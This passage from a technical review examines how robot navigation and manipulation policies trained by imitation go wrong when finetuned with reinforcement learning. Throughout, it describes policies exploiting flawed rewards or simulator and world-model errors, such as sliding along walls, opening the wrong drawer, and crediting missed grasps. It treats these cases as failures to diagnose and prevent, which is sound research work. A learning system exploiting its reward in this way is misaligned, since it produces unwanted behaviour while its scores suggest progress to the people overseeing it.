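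Labels from the planner's own executions helped more. Using them for half of the 500-label budget raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. Adding a penalty for disagreement among five scorers raised it further to 975, above the cloned policy's return.

Bakshi and Bose also tried best-of-$N$ selection with a learned verifier. When the verifier was trained on 500 pairs, choosing from 16 or more candidates gave a worse action than taking a single noisy one. With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every $N$ they tried. Search also helped on a window-opening task, however few labels the scorer had. The tasks are simulated, most results come from ten runs, and Bakshi and Bose supplied the human labels for the arm tasks themselves.

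### Practising inside a learned simulator

Even with a correct reward, a policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulator during finetuning, as the navigation agents did when they slid along walls. Some teams now replace the hand-built simulator with a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after each action. The policy can then train on predicted video without wearing out a robot.

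*WoVR* (2026) describes the danger for policies trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in a world model. In its example, the world model shows a successful grasp, but the same actions on the real robot miss the object. Training on such video rewards the policy for the miss. Once the policy finds an error like this, further training reinforces it, so errors that would average out in a random sample can come to dominate. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that errors compound along the policy's path, and that a fixed world model fails most often in situations the policy reaches only after reinforcement learning has changed it.

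The demonstrations contribute to the problem. *VLAW* (2026) attributes over-optimistic world models to training data that consist mostly of successes. A model trained on few failed grasps has little basis for predicting them. The same lack of failures that leaves an imitation policy without recovery skills can therefore also prevent the simulator from producing realistic failures.

In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot play with objects unsupervised, following varied instructions that a language model proposed. They compared a world model trained on six hours of this play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Training on play instead of demonstrations reduced a measure of visual error from 0.080 to 0.066 for missed grasps, but only from 0.084 to 0.082 for successful executions. They report that reinforcement learning inside their world model improved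 real-world success by up to 65%, so practice on generated video can transfer to real robots.

The clearest measurement of exploitation comes from a planner rather than a finetuned imitation policy. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner through a frozen world model to move a cube. In failed episodes, the gripper missed the cube, but the world model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Better search could not have fixed these errors, because the world model already predicted success. The paper then corrected the world model with the planner's failures and retrained the planner. On the harder version of the task, performance rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another.

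*HaWMPO* (2026) leaves the world model unchanged and trains a second network to estimate how unreliable each imagined run is, so that unreliable runs get less weight in finetuning. It reports better results than earlier methods on simulated manipulation tasks. But the second network learns from hand-designed warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss errors that don't produce them. Correcting the world model with the policy's own failures avoids this weakness, but the corrections have to continue as the policy changes. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* does not establish when exploitation will return.

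## Telling over-optimisation from overfitting, forgetting and noise

Luo and colleagues could attribute the wrong drawers to Robometer because they had also trained the same policy on the true outcome. Most teams have no such control and see only that performance rises and then falls. They need to know why before they choose a remedy.

### Four curves

A team can narrow down the cause by plotting the proxy reward and a measure of the outcome throughout finetuning, separately for training and held-out scenes. The outcome measure must not share the reward's errors. If the reward comes from a network that scores camera images, the outcome could come from the simulator's record of where objects ended up, or from a person who watches the videos. The outcome measure should also count different kinds of failure separately, because success and wrong-object failures rose together in the drawer experiments.

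The curves are comparable only if the team produces them all the same way. The rewards logged during training come from a policy that is still changing and samples its actions at random, while a validation run may use a fixed policy that always takes the most probable action. It is safer to save checkpoints of the policy at intervals, starting with the imitation policy, and run each one on fixed sets of episodes from both groups of scenes.

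The table shows what to expect from each cause once the trouble has started.

| Cause | Proxy, training | Outcome, training | Proxy, held-out | Outcome, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit that works in any house | rises | falls | rises | falls |
| Exploit that works only in training houses | rises | falls | flat or falls | flat or falls |
| Learned reward that is wrong only in new houses | rises | rises | rises | falls |
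| Memorised training houses | rises | rises | flat or falls | flat or falls |
| Forgotten skill that only held-out episodes need | rises | rises | falls | falls |
| Unstable training | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| Simulator loophole that also fools the outcome measure | rises | rises | rises | rises |

A good first check is to plot the proxy reward in training scenes, leaving out any other terms the training program adds to it, such as a KL penalty. A policy that is exploiting its reward collects more of it, so if the curve falls, the problem probably lies in the training process.

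Overfitting and forgetting can produce identical curves. To separate them, the team can test the old skill in a training house. For example, finetuning might use only ground-floor episodes. If the robot then fails on a staircase in a training house where the imitation policy succeeded, it has forgotten how to climb. If it climbs stairs in training houses but not in new ones, it has probably overfitted.

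Exploiting a simulator loophole, as agents did when they slid along walls, looks just like real progress, so the team can detect it only by testing a real robot or examining the paths closely. When the reward is simply 1 for success, the proxy and the outcome are nearly the same measurement, so the four curves reduce to two. The team then needs another measure, such as collisions or fidelity to the instructed route, to find out whether the robot is succeeding in an unwanted way.

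### An early fall caused by an untrained critic

When Ramrakhya and colleagues began finetuning with a randomly initialised critic, the robot almost immediately became less successful at finding objects such as beds in the training houses. Success recovered later as the critic improved. Because the reward was success itself, reward fell too, so the robot was not over-optimising it.

The advantage formula explains why a bad critic does so much damage. *PIRLNav* combines actual rewards with the critic's predictions at later steps:

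$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$. A success 50 steps ahead counts for 0.61 in the discounted return, but it enters this sum directly with a weight of only about 0.05. The critic's predictions have to supply the rest. If they are random, most of what the policy learns about a distant bed is noise.

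In the full schedule, the critic trains alone for the first 8 million steps. Over the next 4 million, the policy's learning rate (the size of its updates) rises from zero and the critic's falls to meet it. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the parts separately, starting from a policy cloned from 20,000 demonstrations:

| Training | Success in validation houses | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 52.0% | 20.6% |
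| Finetuning with an untrained critic | 53.6% | 28.6% |
| Critic trained first | 56.7% | 27.7% |
| Critic first, policy's learning rate raised gradually | 58.2% | 26.7% |
| Critic first, critic's learning rate lowered gradually | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Full schedule | 61.9% | 27.9% |

All five finetuned versions used the same demonstrations and the same reward, so a flawed reward doesn't explain the 8.3-point gap between naive finetuning and the full schedule. Tuning doesn't explain it either, because the team reported the best of three learning rates for naive finetuning but did not tune the full schedule.

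Naive finetuning had the highest SPL in the table, so tracking only SPL would have hidden the problem. The average directness of its successful runs (SPL divided by success) was 53%, compared with 45% for the full schedule and 40% for the clone. This may be because the early damage removed some of the longer searches, leaving mostly easy episodes among the successes.

### Unstable finetuning of large policies

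Larger policies can fail more dramatically. *FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024) finetuned SPOC, a transformer policy that had learned several household tasks by cloning. It used PPO and a reward of 1 for completing the task. In unseen simulated houses, success at fetching an object rose from 14.0% to 66.9%.

They then changed one training choice at a time and kept the reward. Each of these changes quickly reduced success at fetching to zero:

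- multiplying the learning rate by ten, to a value that had worked for training from scratch;
- letting the policy and the critic share a network, so that the critic's updates also alter the features on which the policy's actions depend;
- adding an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for spreading its probability over more actions;
- replacing PPO with soft actor-critic, a method that also learns from runs of earlier versions of the policy.

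The entropy bonus is the least clear-cut of these, because it changes what training maximises. It rewards randomness from the first update, while the task reward arrives only in the few runs that succeed. The whole training objective could therefore rise as success disappears, which would look like reward exploitation, although the task reward alone would fall.

Hu and colleagues also applied the *PIRLNav* method to SPOC, with the same sparse reward and two to three times as much training as their own method received:

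| Task | SPOC, cloned | *PIRLNav* method | *FLaRe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 55.0% | 20.0% | 85.0% |
| Fetching an object | 14.0% | 0.0% | 66.9% |
| Picking up an object | 90.1% | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Visiting rooms | 40.5% | 12.5% | 70.4% |

The last column rules out a bad reward as the cause of the drop between the first two columns, even where success fell from 90.1% to zero, because *FLaRe* used the same reward. *FLaRe* is also the source of the comparison, so the *PIRLNav* schedule may not have been well tuned for this network, but that would still be a problem with training, not with the reward.

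The result for finding objects also bears on overfitting. *FLaRe* finetuned SPOC, which had learned from shortest paths, the same kind of demonstration used for a policy that reached only 43.6% in *PIRLNav*'s validation houses after finetuning. *FLaRe* drew on a collection of 150,000 generated houses, whereas the *PIRLNav* dataset had 120 scenes in all. Its policy reached 85.0% in unseen houses, as expected if the earlier gap came from having too few houses, though the networks and simulators differ too.

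### Forgetting skills that the robot is not yet using

Finetuning can also erase a skill because the robot gets no chance to practise it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states close to the start and states far from it, which the agent can reach only through the close ones. In a house, these might be the ground floor and the upper floor. Because the network uses the same parameters on both floors, practice downstairs can change what the robot would do upstairs, and the robot gets no experience upstairs to correct the change.

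They distinguish two cases of forgetting. In a **state coverage gap**, the pretrained policy is good at the far part of the task but not the close part, so it spends early finetuning on states it had not mastered. In an **imperfect cloning gap**, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that can do both parts. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far part, and its skill there decays while finetuning corrects errors near the start. An imitation policy is especially prone to the second case, even if its demonstrations covered the whole task.

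#### The robot-arm test

Wołczyk and colleagues deliberately created a state coverage gap. In one episode, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do the last two tasks but not the first two.

Ordinary finetuning was almost indistinguishable from training a new policy from scratch. After 100,000 steps, success at the final stage had fallen to zero, although the policy still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. It later relearned the stage, but with different behaviour, so it was not recovering the old skill.

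The team found this forgetting only by testing each stage separately. None of the four curves would have shown it. The arm couldn't yet use the hammer, so its success rate on the whole task started at zero and couldn't drop any lower.

#### Rehearsal as a test for forgetting

If forgetting is the cause, rehearsing the old skill should help even though the reward stays the same. Wołczyk and colleagues compared several ways to retain skills, including two penalties that differ only in the states they cover:

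$$L_{\text{rehearsal}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big],\qquad L_{\text{visited}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the pretrained policy, $\pi$ is the finetuned policy, and $B$ is a stored set of states from pretraining. With rehearsal, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. The penalty on visited states failed completely because the pretrained policy had never learned to use the hammer, and the penalty made the arm imitate that policy there.

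The ranking was reversed in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, where the penalty on visited states beat rehearsal. The starting policy, cloned from a rule-based program, rarely left the first level, so this was an imperfect cloning gap. Ordinary finetuning made the policy worse, but the penalty raised its score from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points.

To test skills the agent seldom used, the team started 200 episodes at the point where the program had first entered a deeper level. One such level is a puzzle that brings no immediate reward but gives access to valuable equipment. During ordinary finetuning, the agent pursued quicker rewards and lost the ability to solve it. This was forgetting, but the reward contributed by giving the agent no short-term reason to keep the skill, so it isn't always possible to separate forgetting from the effects of the reward.

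A penalty for leaving the imitation policy should limit both forgetting and reward exploitation, so if adding one restores performance, either could have caused the decline. Recovery after rehearsal limited to situations that the policy no longer reaches is better evidence of forgetting, because the policy can still exploit its reward everywhere else.

#### Later findings

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters, and some later work on large models found much less forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finetuned vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, on one task after another. The models forgot little with reinforcement learning but did much worse with supervised finetuning. The paper attributes this difference to supervised training raising the probability of the recorded actions, however unlikely they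 were under the model, whereas reinforcement learning works with actions the model already tries. It also attributes some of the low forgetting to the size of the pretrained networks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim about these models.

But *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats forgetting as a central failure of reward finetuning, particularly when the reward is narrow compared with the variety of behaviour the model has learned. It cites VPT, an earlier game-playing agent whose training collapsed after initial progress when its developers removed the KL penalty. It also reports that forgetting is milder when finetuning trains only a small set of added weights.

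These findings conflict less than they appear to because they come from different tests. The work on task sequences tests whether a model can still do its earlier tasks, while Wołczyk and colleagues test whether it can still do the later parts of its current one. A large model could pass the first test and fail the second, so a team can't infer from model size alone that its robot can still climb stairs.

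He, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Seeing to Experiencing*, add a cause that no curve from a simulator can show. If finetuning changes the part of the network that processes images, and all the images are simulated, the robot may lose its ability to interpret real ones. They express the change as

$$\Delta=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\text{real}}[F_{\text{after}}(o)]-\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\text{real}}[F_{\text{before}}(o)]\,\big\rVert,$$

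where $F$ turns an image $o$ into features. A team can compute this from stored photographs without running a robot. A large value is a warning and not proof of harm, since some changes to the features may be useful. He and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the pretrained weights and training an added attention module. Ramrakhya and colleagues also froze their image network, because they found this more stable, so their robot can't have lost its features in this way.

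### How large a fall has to be

A fall may also be chance. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of its measured success rate is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 2,000 episodes and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. The difference between two independently evaluated checkpoints has a standard error $\sqrt2$ times as large, or about 1.6 points. The difference must be at least 1.96 times that, about 3.1 points, to be significant at the usual 95% level, so a fall from 52% to 50% would not be significant.

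Real episodes are rarely independent, because many take place in the same house. If a house is dark or has an awkward staircase, all its episodes are harder. With $m$ episodes per house and a correlation $\rho$ between outcomes in the same house, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues (2023), in *MOPA*, describe two validation sets of 1,050 episodes, one spread over 11 scenes and the other over 30. Yadav, Ramrakhya and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Visual Representation Learning for Embodied Navigation*, use a test set with 4,200 episodes in 14 scenes. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.05, which is an invented but modest figure:

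| Episodes | Scenes | Standard error if independent | Standard error with $\rho=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 11 | 1.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 1,050 | 30 | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 4,200 | 14 | 0.8 points | 3.1 points |

The set with 4,200 episodes gives less precise results than the one with 1,050 episodes in 30 scenes. Once each scene has a few dozen episodes, adding scenes improves precision far more than adding episodes.

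Pairing, by contrast, reduces the standard error. If both checkpoints attempt the same episodes, the difficulty of each house affects both and largely cancels out. The standard error then depends on how many episodes changed outcome. Suppose that, of 2,000 episodes, the later checkpoint fails 120 that the earlier one solved and solves 80 that the earlier one failed. Success has fallen by 2 points, and the standard error of the change is about $\sqrt{120+80}/2000$, or 0.7 points. The threshold drops from 3.1 points to 1.4, so this fall is probably real.

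The changes may still be concentrated in a few houses. If most of the 120 lost episodes were in two houses with stairs, the team has little evidence about houses in general. It should compute the change for each house and estimate the uncertainty from how much the change varies between houses. The pattern can also suggest a cause. For example, losses only where there are stairs suggest that the policy has lost a skill.

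None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. Performance might not fall at all in a second finetuning run with a different random seed, so a team needs several runs before it can attribute a fall to its method.

### How reporting the best checkpoint hides a fall

Many published results couldn't show a collapse even if one had happened, because they report only the best checkpoint. Yadav and colleagues trained object-search agents for about 475 million steps, evaluated a checkpoint roughly every 30 million steps over the last 240 million, and reported the one with the highest validation success. Ye and colleagues and Maksymets and colleagues selected checkpoints in a similar way, using SPL. If an agent had peaked halfway through training and then lost ten points, the published table would include the peak but not the drop.

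Choosing the checkpoint with the best score also inflates the published score, another case of regressional Goodhart. If eight checkpoints are equally good and the team evaluates each independently, the highest score will on average be about 1.4 standard errors above their true level. With a standard error of 1.1 points, that is 1.6 points. The inflation is smaller when all the checkpoints attempt the same episodes, because they then share much of the noise.

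The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on the validation set and report its score on a third set of scenes, the test set, which plays no part in any decision. The agent of Yadav and colleagues scored 28.6% on validation and 23.2% on test, and the five others for which they give both scores also did worse on test, by between 1.8 and 6.3 points. Checkpoint selection could explain some of this drop, but probably not most of it. The test set has 18 different houses, which may be harder. A reward can't have caused the lower test score of Yadav and colleagues' main agent, because it learned entirely by imitation. The best *PIRLNav* policy also lost 5.4 points, from 70.4% on validation to 65.0% on test.

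An untouched test set corrects the score but doesn't show what happened after the peak. To show that, a team has to publish the whole curve, or at least the final checkpoint's score beside the best one's. Comparing those two scores is biased towards finding a collapse. In the example with eight equally good checkpoints, the last would score 1.6 points below the best on average. A team can avoid this bias by choosing the peak on one half of the validation scenes and measuring the fall on the other half.

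### Training and validation curves in *Memo*

*Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) plots performance in training and validation houses together. Its agent looks for a series of objects in one house. It periodically compresses its experience into a few summary tokens, which serve as long-term memory that it can use in later searches. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, without imitation, in 37 houses and tested it in 12 others. The reward combined a dense term for approaching the target, a small penalty per step and a bonus for success.

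Validation success rises for roughly the first 10,000 steps and then declines. The horizontal axis shows how long a trained agent has spent in the house, not how long it has been training. The policy's weights don't change along the curve, so the decline is not validation collapse, although it looks similar.

The training curves show that versions with 16, 32 and 64 summary tokens do equally well in training houses for about 7,500 steps, after which the 16- and 64-token versions deteriorate faster than the 32-token one. Since performance falls even in the training houses, unfamiliar rooms can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues attribute the decline to the length of the agent's history, because trials lasted 4,096 steps in training but 32,000 in evaluation. When they continued training with trials four times as long, performance held up better.

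A similar comparison distinguishes poor learning from poor generalisation. The standard agent compresses its experience at slightly random intervals. A version with fixed intervals did worse in its training houses than the standard agent did in new ones, so its low validation score was not mainly due to overfitting.

These plots show only the outcome, so they provide two of the four curves and can't test for reward exploitation. *Memo* does report a drop in performance during training, in a small grid world where an agent has to find an invisible key and then a door. A comparison agent that kept its full history got worse after 35 to 40 million steps in all three runs. The reward was 1 for the key and 1 for the door, which leaves little room for exploitation, and Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training.

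## Trials of methods that limit over-optimisation

Ramrakhya and colleagues prevented the early fall in their search robot's success by training the critic first, without changing the reward or the demonstrations. Other teams keep the policy close to the behaviour it imitated, restrict which parts of the network can change, widen the training data or make the reward more conservative. Most of these teams judged their method by whether success rose. A rise in success can show that a method prevents forgetting or unstable training, but it is weak evidence that the method deals with a wrong reward, because success and unwanted behaviour can rise together, as they did when Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm to open drawers.

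### Anchors to the imitation policy

The best-known trial of a KL penalty in an embodied task was in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to imitate players in about 70,000 hours of online videos. A second network, trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded play, inferred the players' key presses and mouse movements from the videos. The team then trained the policy with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes. The agent received a reward for each item on the way from logs to the pickaxe, and the rewards were larger for later items.

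During training, Baker and colleagues also penalised the KL divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of the pretrained one, to protect skills that the agent could not use yet. For example, the cloned model's training data showed people smelting iron, but the model never got far enough in the game to smelt any itself. Wołczyk and colleagues would call this an imperfect cloning gap.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Result of reward training |
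|---|---|---|
| Random | – | Almost no reward |
| Cloned from all videos | Yes | Reward of about 13; gets as far as iron ore and furnaces |
| Cloned further on early-game videos | Yes | Reward of about 25; diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Cloned further on early-game videos | No | Early items only; progress stalls after 100,000 episodes |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. The last two rows differ only in the penalty, so a flawed reward can't explain the stall. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot how to craft a wooden pickaxe while learning to chop logs.

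The weight of the penalty shrinks during training. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep*, which finetuned a VPT model to collect single items, gives a schedule: the 2023 paper starts the weight at 0.1 and multiplies it by 0.999 after every iteration, so that

$$\beta_n=0.1\times0.999^{\,n}.$$

The penalty's weight halves about every 693 iterations and drops below 0.001 after about 4,600. According to the paper, the penalty prevents forgetting early in training but then has to weaken so that the agent can reach an optimal policy. The team found that the penalty still mattered when they froze most of the network.

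A decaying penalty helps prevent forgetting, because the risk is greatest before the agent has reached the later parts of its task. But the penalty is weakest late in training, when the agent is most likely to exploit a flawed reward. A team that distrusts its reward would do better to keep the penalty's weight fixed or stop training early.

The penalty also didn't preserve abilities that the diamond task never used. *GROOT* (2023) compared several VPT agents on a range of Minecraft tasks and found that the reward-trained one had lost most abilities unrelated to mining diamonds. Wherever the testers placed it, it first looked for trees and prepared to mine. The version before reward training explored better. This loss matters a great deal if the designer wanted a general player, but not if they wanted only diamonds.

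#### A search task that did better without the penalty

Ramrakhya and colleagues tried the VPT method on the task of finding objects in unfamiliar houses. They started from a policy cloned from 20,000 demonstrations, set the critic's initial weights to zero and replaced the usual entropy bonus with a decaying KL penalty. Success in validation houses was 59.7%, compared with 53.6% for naive finetuning and 61.9% for their own method, which trains the critic first and has no KL penalty. SPL was 28.6% with the VPT method and 27.9% with theirs.

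The VPT method recovered 6.1 of the 8.3 points that separate naive finetuning from the full schedule, probably because its penalty kept the policy from changing much while the critic was still poor. Training the critic first removes that problem without running a second, frozen policy on every observation. The two methods weren't tested together, so the penalty might still help once the critic is good.

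An anchor is therefore not always needed, but this result has a narrow scope. The reward was success itself, which left the robot little to exploit, so the trial couldn't test how well a penalty prevents exploitation. With a flawed reward, a penalty on actions would also leave changes in where the robot goes largely unpenalised, which occupancy penalties are meant to correct.

#### Anchoring to the demonstrations

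A policy can also stay close to the demonstrations themselves. A demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG) adds a cloning term to each reward update. In simplified form, the update is

$$g=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat A\big]+\lambda_k\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\lambda_k$ is the weight of the cloning term at update $k$. The second term pulls the policy towards what people did, so it doesn't preserve the mistakes of the imitation policy, as a KL penalty can. But it acts only in states that occur in the demonstrations. If the robot is pressed against a bedroom wall where no demonstrator ever stood, only the reward tells it what to do.

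According to Ramrakhya and colleagues, DAPG reduced the practice needed to train a dexterous robot hand, using few enough demonstrations to fit in a computer's memory. The team ruled the method out for its own robot because the images from 77,000 searches would fill more than two terabytes. Faster learning is not evidence that the method restrains a policy with a bad reward.

### Limits on which parts of the network can change

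Freezing part of a network protects what that part has learned. In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested partial freezing on NavDP, a diffusion policy that turns random noise into a path of 24 waypoints. For each camera view, their method samples 16 paths and scores them on a small map built from the robot's depth image, without driving any of them. It then makes the paths that score above average more likely. They trained only the output layer and the last five of 16 decoder layers, which together hold 11.8 million of the model's 173.6 million parameters, and froze the rest.

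| Parts trained | Success in unseen homes |
|---|---|
| None (imitation policy) | 52.0% |
| Last two decoder layers | 57.3% ± 1.4 |
| Last five decoder layers | 58.7% ± 1.4 |
| Whole model | 52.0% ± 6.6 |

Training the whole model gave no average gain, and the results varied far more between the three random seeds. Sheng and colleagues suggest that unrestricted training erased pretrained skills and became unstable. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and a learning rate that suits five layers may be too high for the whole model. In the training homes, success rose from 60.1% to 68.7%. Validation success rose by less, so the gap between the two widened slightly, from 8.1 points to 10.0.

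Sheng and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to zero. They write that an ablation supports this choice, but their ablation tables contain no run with the penalty.

Sheng and colleagues measured success and path efficiency in simulation but did not measure exploitation, although there is an obvious way to exploit the reward. The score depends on the depth image, so a path through a glass door that the depth camera misses would count as safe. They also kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward, which favours a policy that exploits the reward, if there is one. The tests on a four-legged robot are a better check, because any collision counted as a failure. The finetuned policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the imitation policy in 10 of 20, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. In one failure, the robot tried to go under a table that was too low. Sheng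 and colleagues propose an extra penalty for low clearance, so they treat this failure at least partly as a gap in the reward.

#### A trainable copy beside the frozen layer

The navigation model of He and colleagues, S2E, learned from 100 hours of robot videos. Its cross-attention layers relate possible movements, $Q$, to features of the camera images, $K$ and $V$. The residual attention module freezes such a layer, $\psi$, and trains a copy beside it:

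$$Q'=\psi(Q;K,V;\Theta)+Z_2\big(\psi(Z_1(Q);K,V;\Theta')\big).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the frozen parameters, $\Theta'$ is the trainable copy, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are linear layers that start at zero. Before the first update, the second term is zero, so the policy is identical to the imitation policy. The copy affects the policy more as the linear layers move away from zero. This gradual change protects the policy from noisy updates early in reinforcement learning, but nothing limits how large the second term can grow later.

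In tests among random obstacles in 3D reconstructions of real places, the module had a 57% success rate and averaged 0.69 collisions. Training the decoder layers themselves on the reward gave a 39% success rate and 0.91 collisions, and supervised finetuning gave 49% and 0.77. In real-world tests, the success rate rose from 32% to 51% on wheeled robots and from 34% to 55% on four-legged robots, and collisions fell on both.

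The robot learned in one simulator and improved both in different scenes and on real pavements, so its progress can't have depended entirely on a loophole in the first simulator, which is one cause of misleading scores. The collision counts are less informative about the reward, because the reward penalises collisions.

The success rate also doesn't reflect every collision, because an episode with up to two collisions can still count as a success. Among moving pedestrians, S2E succeeded in 74% of episodes and averaged 1.50 collisions, while a rival model, MBRA, succeeded in 71% and averaged 1.01. Comparing the models by success rate alone would therefore favour S2E, even though it hit people and obstacles more often.

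Freezing layers or adding residual modules does not restrict which behaviour earns the most reward. When Luo and colleagues froze an entire robot-arm policy and trained only a selector for its starting noise, the robot still learned to open the wrong drawer. Freezing can preserve a skill, but even a tightly constrained policy can exploit a reward if it already produces the wrong behaviour occasionally.

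#### Reweighting sampled paths

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *X-NavDP*, also finetuned NavDP, but they changed the update rule. The method samples a group of paths from the same position and uses a critic to estimate each path's value, $Q_i$. It then trains the network to reproduce the better paths, giving each one the weight

$$w_i=\exp\!\big(\tilde Q_i/\lambda\big),\qquad \tilde Q_i=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{c\,(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sigma+\varepsilon},\,-h,\,h\right),$$

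where $\bar Q$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and $c$, $h$ and $\lambda$ control how strongly the update favours high values. Learning from sampled paths avoids passing gradients back through the whole denoising process, which tends to make training unstable.

The team compared several ways of finetuning NavDP in 24 scenes, averaged over a wheeled robot, a four-legged one and a humanoid:

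| Method | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 53.5% | 50.8% |
| DPPO (policy gradients through the denoising steps) | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| DSRL (trains only the choice of starting noise) | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Reweighting with values normalised across positions | 71.6% | 67.3% |
| X-NavDP | 80.5% | 74.8% |

In the main test, with 40 unseen scenes, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 84.3%. On real robots in difficult layouts, successes rose from 9 of 90 trials to 58 of 90, a difference too large to be due to chance.

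The ranking of the rival methods is less certain. DPPO did very badly here, but in the experiments of Sheng and colleagues it slightly improved the same base policy, from 52.0% to 52.7%, so its performance depends heavily on the implementation. Sheng and colleagues' own frozen-layer policy scored 68.7% in *X-NavDP*'s test of wheeled robots in homes, where NavDP without finetuning scored 68.1%. That test required the robot to stop within 0.5 metres of the goal, whereas Sheng and colleagues allowed 1.5 metres.

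The weights resemble the exponential reweighting from the theory of finetuning, with one important difference. Each update starts from the latest policy and not from the imitation policy. If the values stayed fixed, $n$ updates would give

$$\pi_n\ \propto\ \pi_0\,e^{\,nQ/\lambda},$$

which is a single reweighting with $\beta=\lambda/n$. Twenty gentle updates at $\lambda=1$ would amount to one at $\beta=0.05$, the strength at which the robot in the invented example stopped at the sofa in 60% of runs. The rule keeps each step small and stable, but it does not anchor the policy.

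Normalising within a group could also magnify the critic's errors. Four paths with values of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 get the same normalised scores as four with values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This helps in a dead end, where every path has a low value and the robot still has to learn which is least bad. But if the differences of 0.01 are only noise in the critic, the update gives them as much weight as real differences.

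X-NavDP also deliberately goes beyond the demonstrations. It mixes paths towards the goal with paths that NavDP generates without a goal, and sometimes reverses their direction, so that the robot tries backing up and moving sideways. Without these variations, training collapsed. A strong anchor to the imitation policy would have suppressed the manoeuvres that get a robot out of a dead end. Yang and colleagues report only success and SPL, so we can't tell from the trial whether the new manoeuvres are safe, but they mention that the humanoid's arms can touch obstacles in narrow passages.

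### Wider scenes and demonstrations

Better data are the most direct remedy when a policy overfits or lacks a skill, but more data of the same kind may add little. Increasing the video samples for S2E from 250,000 to 750,000 raised success by only 2%, while reinforcement learning raised it by 15% with no new recordings.

Training in more houses isn't enough by itself to teach a robot to search either. In a comparison by Ramrakhya and colleagues, ProcTHOR-Large, which trained in 10,000 computer-generated houses, succeeded in 54% of test episodes. Their own robot, which trained on human demonstrations and only 120 scanned scenes, succeeded in 65%. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the demonstrations or the number of houses mattered. Hu and colleagues got their strong results by combining generated houses with behaviour cloning and reward training.

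The Minecraft experiments show how hard it is to predict which demonstrations will help. The model trained to imitate all the videos made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while proficient players made 5.44. Further imitation training on videos of the first minutes of a game multiplied the model's rate by 2.5. Using recordings of people building a simple house instead multiplied it by 213 and taught the model to make stone tools. Yet in preliminary experiments by Baker and colleagues, reward training worked better when it started from the model further trained on early-game videos.

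*AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the success of the early-game model to its videos, in which players consistently make crafting tables and simple tools. That may explain why it did better than the original model, but not why it did better than the one trained on house-building. Perhaps the habits learned from house-building led that model away from mining. A team would have to run the reward stage to find out which model does best, since skill after cloning predicted the results poorly here, as it did in the comparison of search demonstrations.

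#### Corrections from the last good position

DAgger covers more situations in training by showing the robot what to do after its own mistakes. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* that these corrections can contradict the instructions. If a robot told to walk straight wanders into a side room, the correction begins with turning round, so training teaches it to associate "walk straight" with turning.

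Their system, BudVLN, first makes one attempt at each instruction. If the attempt fails, the simulator returns the robot to the last point that it reached on the described route, and a planner demonstrates the rest from there. If the attempt succeeds, the robot practises for a reward that favours short paths, with a KL penalty. These are the results in unseen buildings on R2R-CE:

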